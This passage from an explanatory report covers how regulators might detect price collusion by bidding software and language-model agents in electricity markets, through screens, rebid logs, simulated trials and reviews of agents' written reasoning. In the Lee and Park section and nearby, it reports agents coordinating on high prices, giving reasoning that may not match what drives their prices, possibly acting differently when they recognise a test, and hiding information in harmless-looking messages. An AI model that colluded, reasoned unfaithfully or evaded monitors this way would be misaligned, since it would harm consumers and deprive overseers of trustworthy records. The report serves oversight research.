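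Even a collusion screen with those error rates would produce mostly false alarms if collusion were rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local markets and firms collude in 20 of them. The screen flags about 19 of the 20, but also 5.4% of the 980 honest markets, which is about 53. Only 27% of the flagged markets are then collusive. The share depends heavily on how common collusion was to begin with:

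| Collusive markets per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 54 | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | 53 | 27% |
| 200 | 192 | 43 | 82% |

Adding a second screen helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. On a day of real scarcity, for example, screens for markup and price level can both give a false alarm. An authority may gain more by starting with markets where it has another reason for suspicion, such as a tip or a software supplier shared by most of the firms. Ofgem's case against the two prepayment suppliers began with anonymous tips.

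## Detecting divergence from records and from an agent's reasoning

An authority that has received a tip, or whose screening has flagged a market, can ask the firms to let it inspect their software. The instructions show what the owner wanted, the inputs show whether the program used a competitor's confidential data, and a log can show why the program made a particular bid. A language-model agent may also leave written reasoning, and a trial in a simulated market can show how a program behaves before its mistakes harm customers. But an inspector who has only one firm's records may find that its program seeks profit lawfully and miss its combined effect with other firms' programs.

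### Reconstructing one battery rebid

Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW and has 100 MWh stored, enough for one hour. At 5:30 p.m., with the market price at $150, its software moves all 100 MW from a $140 price band to a $300 one. The battery stops selling, and the firm gives "change in price forecast" as its reason. At least three explanations would fit:

- The owner is saving energy. The forecast for 7 p.m. has risen from $120 to $290, so waiting earns $29,000 instead of $15,000.
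- The owner is using market power. The forecast has risen only to $121, but the owner also has a gas plant that is selling 400 MW. Without the battery, the price for the hour rises to $200. The gas plant gains $20,000, and the battery loses only $2,900 by selling later.
- The program is coordinating with competitors. The forecast has risen only to $121 and the owner has no other plant, but the program has learned that competitors cut their prices for days after it offers below $300.

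The stated reason is literally true each time, so a useful log has to contain much more. If the owner is saving energy, it might look like this:

| Part of the log | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and threshold | 7 p.m. forecast moved by more than $50 | Whether the stated reason set off the rebid |
| Inputs | 100 MWh stored, price $150, old forecast $120, new forecast $290 | Whether the data were correct and included anything confidential |
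| Objective | This battery's revenue until midnight | Whether the program also counted the income of other plants |
| Owner's limits and overrides | None active | Whether a person made the decision |
| Options compared | Sell now: $15,000. Wait: $29,000 | Why the program preferred this bid |
| Program version and settings | Version number, date of last training | Whether the same inputs produce the same bid again |
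| Output | 100 MW moved from $140 to $300 | Whether the log matches the bid the operator received |

If the owner were using market power, the objective might include the gas plant's revenue. If the program were coordinating, its estimate of the value of selling now would include a loss from competitors' later price cuts. A reinforcement-learning program may combine that loss with other factors in a single number, so the inspector would have to rerun the program with different competitor offers and see whether its bid changed.

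The Australian Energy Regulator asks for much of this in its August 2026 bulletin. It suggests recording the program's instructions, the triggers and their thresholds, and any standing instructions to an outside supplier. It would accept automatic logs as the firm's record if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each decision. The bulletin does not specifically mention program versions, rejected options or the owner's other plants, so a firm could follow it closely and still leave an outsider unable to tell saving from market power.

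How easily a log can capture the decision logic depends on the software. Fluence (2026) says the bidding system it sells for batteries and renewable plants uses machine learning to forecast prices, then optimises the bid within limits set by the trader, the market rules and the equipment. An outsider with the forecast and the limits could repeat that optimisation. Fluence contrasts this with methods such as reinforcement learning, whose decisions are hard to interpret. A log of those decisions would be of little use without a working copy of the program. Even a forecast can hide a strategy if it predicts how competitors will respond to the battery's own offer.

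The log also has to include what people did. Fluence says traders can set limits on its software or enter a bid by hand, and that the result can be indistinguishable from an automated bid. As evidence of human control, it cites high-price days in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept to unusual price ranges. An investigator who assumed the software had chosen those prices might blame it for traders' decisions.

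A battery that rebids every five minutes makes about 105,000 rebids a year. At 100 kilobytes each, a year's log would take up roughly 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to store but too much for anyone to read. A regulator would need software to check routine entries against public forecasts and the operator's copy of the bids. The regulator could not check the stated objective this way, so it would have to trust the firm or run the program itself.

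### Trials before a program enters the market

A log covers only situations that have already happened, so before using a program, a firm can run it in a simulated market with a full transmission line, a failed power plant or a competitor that suddenly cuts its price. Rare conditions deserve particular attention. In *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), a submission by the Australian Financial Markets Association, members noted that there is little experience of how auto-bidders behave when the market is under stress.

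The CMA suggests that firms using language-model agents consider stress-testing their prompts, because a traditional audit of an algorithm may not be enough. A tester could write the same instructions in ten ways and run each version 20 times in the same market. If nine versions produced prices near the competitive benchmark and one produced prices far above it, the firm would know which wording to avoid. Reading the prompts would not be enough, since Fish and colleagues' two prompts both looked harmless but led to very different prices. The CMA also suggests adding explicit instructions against collusion, but these need testing too, because similar warnings had very different effects on different models.

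The choice of competitors in the trial matters just as much. A program that faces only plants offering at cost has no competitor to coordinate with and will probably pass. If a supplier sells the program to several firms, the trial should include copies of it. The trial should also last long enough for the programs to adapt. When Calvano and colleagues matched their trained programs with new partners, the programs lost most of their extra profit at first but later regained much of it, so a short trial would have missed the problem.

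Even a long trial cannot cover everything. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) says rigorous testing is likely to be essential, but warns that it may be impossible to determine an AI component's overall uncertainty. It therefore recommends continued monitoring for changes in behaviour, for example by comparing the live system with a simulated copy. This comparison would reveal a program that had drifted from what the firm tested, but not one that had coordinated from the start, because the copy would coordinate too.

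### How Lee and Park measured the accuracy of reasoning

Although an agent's written reasoning looks like the easiest record to monitor because it is in ordinary language, it helps only if it reflects what drives the agent's prices. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested this in September with nine language models in the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues had used.

In each run, two copies of the same model set prices for 300 rounds. Each model had six or ten runs, and eight of the models also played in markets with three sellers. The agents saw every seller's last price and their own total profit so far, and wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price. Half the runs used a profit prompt and half an undercutting prompt, both similar to Fish and colleagues'.

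Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness. Structural faithfulness is whether the agent names the right causes. In the two-seller market, another language model read the agent's reasoning and listed each causal claim, such as "a lower competitor price reduces my sales". Lee and Park then used statistical tests to look for the same links in the data. For instance, they counted a link from the competitor's price to the agent's price if the competitor's past prices helped predict the agent's next price. The score is higher when the claimed links agree with those found in the data. The list of claims was fairly reliable, as a check of 40 texts found that 87% of the extracted claims were actually in the reasoning.

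Intent faithfulness is how closely the agent's stated attitude matches its prices. Lee and Park classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral based on its wording. They classified each price as competitive if clearly below the competitor's last price, cooperative if clearly above, and neutral otherwise. The intent gap is 0 if the three categories have the same shares in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if no category appears in both.

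| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Structural score, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 19% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −30% | −55% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −82% | −68% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
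| Gemma 9B | −89% | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −113% | −59% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −220% | −157% | 0.67 | 0.35 |

A profit gain of 0% again means the competitive profit, and 100% means the monopoly profit. The first three models are commercial, and the others are smaller models that anyone can download.

The two-seller profit gains are probably too high. With the profit prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 104%, but sellers cannot jointly earn more than the monopoly profit, which corresponds to 100%. Lee and Park put the competitive profit at 0.183 and the monopoly profit at 0.316, while Calvano and colleagues calculated 0.223 and 0.338 for the same market. With Calvano and colleagues' figures, the three commercial models' gains would be about 78%, 30% and 8%, still above the competitive level.

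### Why accuracy did not separate the agents

GPT-5 had the highest structural score and kept its profits well above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the most but had one of the lowest scores. Llama-3.1 8B scored about the same as Sonnet but undercut its rivals so heavily that it priced below cost in a three-seller run. An inspector could not have told from the structural scores alone which agents kept prices high.

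Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit gain and structural score. The averages in their table give about +0.50 instead, but with only nine models, either figure could be due to chance.

The four models with the highest profits had intent gaps of 0.23 or less, and the other five had gaps of 0.33 or more. Agents that kept prices high gave reasoning that matched their prices better, so a monitor that looked for dishonesty by flagging mismatches would mostly have flagged agents that were charging too little. Those agents were all small models, and their mismatches may reflect limited skill.

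Both measures also work less well when coordination is stable. In one three-seller run with Sonnet, each seller's reasoning referred to both competitors, making six links in total, but the tests found only one of them in the prices. Lee and Park count this as unfaithful reasoning. In a run that they plot, however, the Sonnet sellers settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. When a price hardly moves, the tests can detect little, even if the agent watches its competitors closely and would respond to a price cut.

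The intent measure has a similar problem. It compares the two sellers' prices with each other, not with the competitive price, so two sellers that both charge the monopoly price count as neutral. It also compares totals over the whole run, so an agent could write cooperative reasoning in the first 150 rounds, price cooperatively only in the last 150, and still have a gap of zero.

### What written reasoning is still good for

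These results rule out treating accurate reasoning as a sign that an agent competes, or inaccurate reasoning as a sign that it colludes. They do not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect" collusion. Testing that claim would require having a monitor read the texts and guess which markets had high prices, then counting its errors. Lee and Park write that a regulator could identify coordination by the two Claude models from the reasoning alone. They conclude, more cautiously than the subtitle, that such monitoring cannot be the only safeguard.

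A plan to keep prices up with competitors in an agent's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence of innocence. Lee and Park cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that when reasoning models used a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An agent can also describe restraint in ordinary business language, such as "a stable price protects long-run profit", which a competitive seller might write too.

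Lee and Park suggest checking the agent's explanation by giving it hypothetical competitor prices. Suppose an agent charges 1.90 and writes that its customers are loyal. The inspector tells the agent that the competitor has cut its price to 1.60. If the agent keeps its price, the explanation fits. If it drops to 1.40 and then returns to 1.90 after the competitor does, loyalty does not explain its behaviour. The inspector would have to hide the purpose of the test, because an agent that recognised the test might change its answer.

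Another approach would examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text, instead of the text. Researchers could record this activity in simulated markets with and without coordination and train a program to tell the two apart. The program would also have to work in real markets, with other prompts and newer models. Many firms could not provide the data because they rent a commercial model and have no access to its internal activity.

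Even a complete record of the messages between agents may not reveal what they shared. The CMA notes research in which agents concealed information in harmless-looking messages.

### Who has to keep records

Australian generators must give reasons for rebids and keep records made at the time, whether a person or a program makes the bid. The August bulletin explains how the Australian Energy Regulator would like firms to do this for automated bids, but it is not legally binding. The regulator advises firms to vet software suppliers before signing a contract, make sure they can adapt the software to their own plant, and check it regularly. It considers bidding riskier if the firm cannot verify or adjust a bid before it reaches the market operator. Suppliers may also be liable if they are involved in a breach.

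The regulator had planned to put its expectations into its rebidding guideline, with an indicative date of 16 September for the final version (AER, 2026). It delayed the revision because the market operator had proposed pausing the wider reform that prompted it, and issued the bulletin in the meantime. The suggestions about automated records become binding only if the regulator writes them into the guideline.

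Since a 2024 revision, REMIT, the European Union's regulation on wholesale energy market integrity, has required firms that trade by algorithm to notify regulators, control and test their systems, and keep records that let regulators check compliance.

In Britain, Ofgem published its guidance in May 2026 as good practice alongside existing licence conditions. Ofgem asks firms to keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, in enough detail, where necessary, for others to review the inputs and check the processing. For pricing and trading, it also asks for an audit trail confirming that the firm has tested the system for possible breaches of competition law. The detail required depends on the risk, so a small battery owner can keep simpler records, but a large trader could also argue that a brief record is enough.

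The CMA's advice on auditing data and testing prompts lists steps that firms may consider. Firms have an incentive to follow it because the CMA can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover for breaking competition law. However, if a stress test found collusive prices and the firm used the program anyway, the test report would be evidence that it had known of the risk.

### Objections from firms and consumer advocates

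The Australian consultation revealed several disagreements about record-keeping. In *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), Neoen, a renewable energy company that operates large batteries in Australia, opposes much of what the regulator suggested, including external requirements to certify, test, govern and record bidding models, and to be able to suspend them at any time. Neoen argues that internal testing is already standard and that outside requirements would slow its response to the market. It considers the software essential for managing a portfolio across several regions and markets. Because Neoen depends on the software, it also has reason to keep a tested fallback, such as simple offers that a trader can submit by hand if the software fails.

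Neoen also wants technology-neutral rules. A trader may set the limits and let software choose the bid, or choose the bid and let software fill in the form, so deciding which bids to label as automated would be arbitrary. Neoen thinks compliance should depend on the reason for a rebid, not the mechanism. This is persuasive for a single bid, but researchers would still need the label to study how the software affects prices. Neoen accepts that the market could suffer if a large enough share of assets relied on the same supplier's software without proper separation between customers.

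By contrast, state-owned SEC Energy's *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) supports adding the letters "AB" to the code of each automated bid and clarifying how far suppliers should make their decision logic transparent. But to reduce paperwork, it would also allow one standard reason for battery rebids, such as "Autobidder Optimisation". In the battery example, that phrase would fit saving, market power and coordination equally well. A standard reason would be harmless only if the firm also kept the detailed log.

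AFMA reports that a number of its members find some automated rebid reasons inadequate for judging a bid's purpose, but it considers it premature to cover auto-bidders in the guideline before AEMC completes its own review. It also opposes extending liability to software suppliers, arguing that provisions like the one the regulator cites typically catch "getaway drivers, not car manufacturers". That comparison fits a supplier that sells a general tool, but it is less convincing if the supplier chooses the strategy, updates it every week and runs it for several competitors.

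Fluence, responding to a separate government consultation, argues that existing law already prohibits collusion and that authorities should show which risks that law cannot address before adding new rules. As a supplier, Fluence has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules. Authorities would also struggle to produce this evidence without better records of what the software does.

Keeping detailed logs also creates a confidentiality risk. The logs contain a firm's forecasts, limits and strategy, which competitors could use to predict its offers. Publishing the logs could make it easier for firms to coordinate. A regulator could receive them in confidence and publish only simple facts, such as whether a bid was automated.

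The Justice and Equity Centre, an Australian law and policy organisation that represents consumers' interests, doubts that transparency would achieve much. Its *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) argues that labelling automated bids may help trace problems afterwards but does not make collusion between AI agents less likely. The regulator would also need the capacity to monitor and process all the bids. The centre considers the proposed duties for AI too vague to enforce, and worries that they would give the impression of regulation without changing how firms behave.

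Like Neoen, the centre thinks it makes little difference whether a person or a program submits a bid, but it draws the opposite conclusion. The regulator now analyses bids one by one, and the centre wants it to have new powers to examine them alongside everything the firm owns and how concentrated the market is. If the battery's owner had told its trader to protect the gas plant's income, the trader might have set a minimum price of $300 in the software. The battery's log would then show the program applying that limit, but an investigator would need the gas plant's sales and the trader's instructions to find the reason for it.
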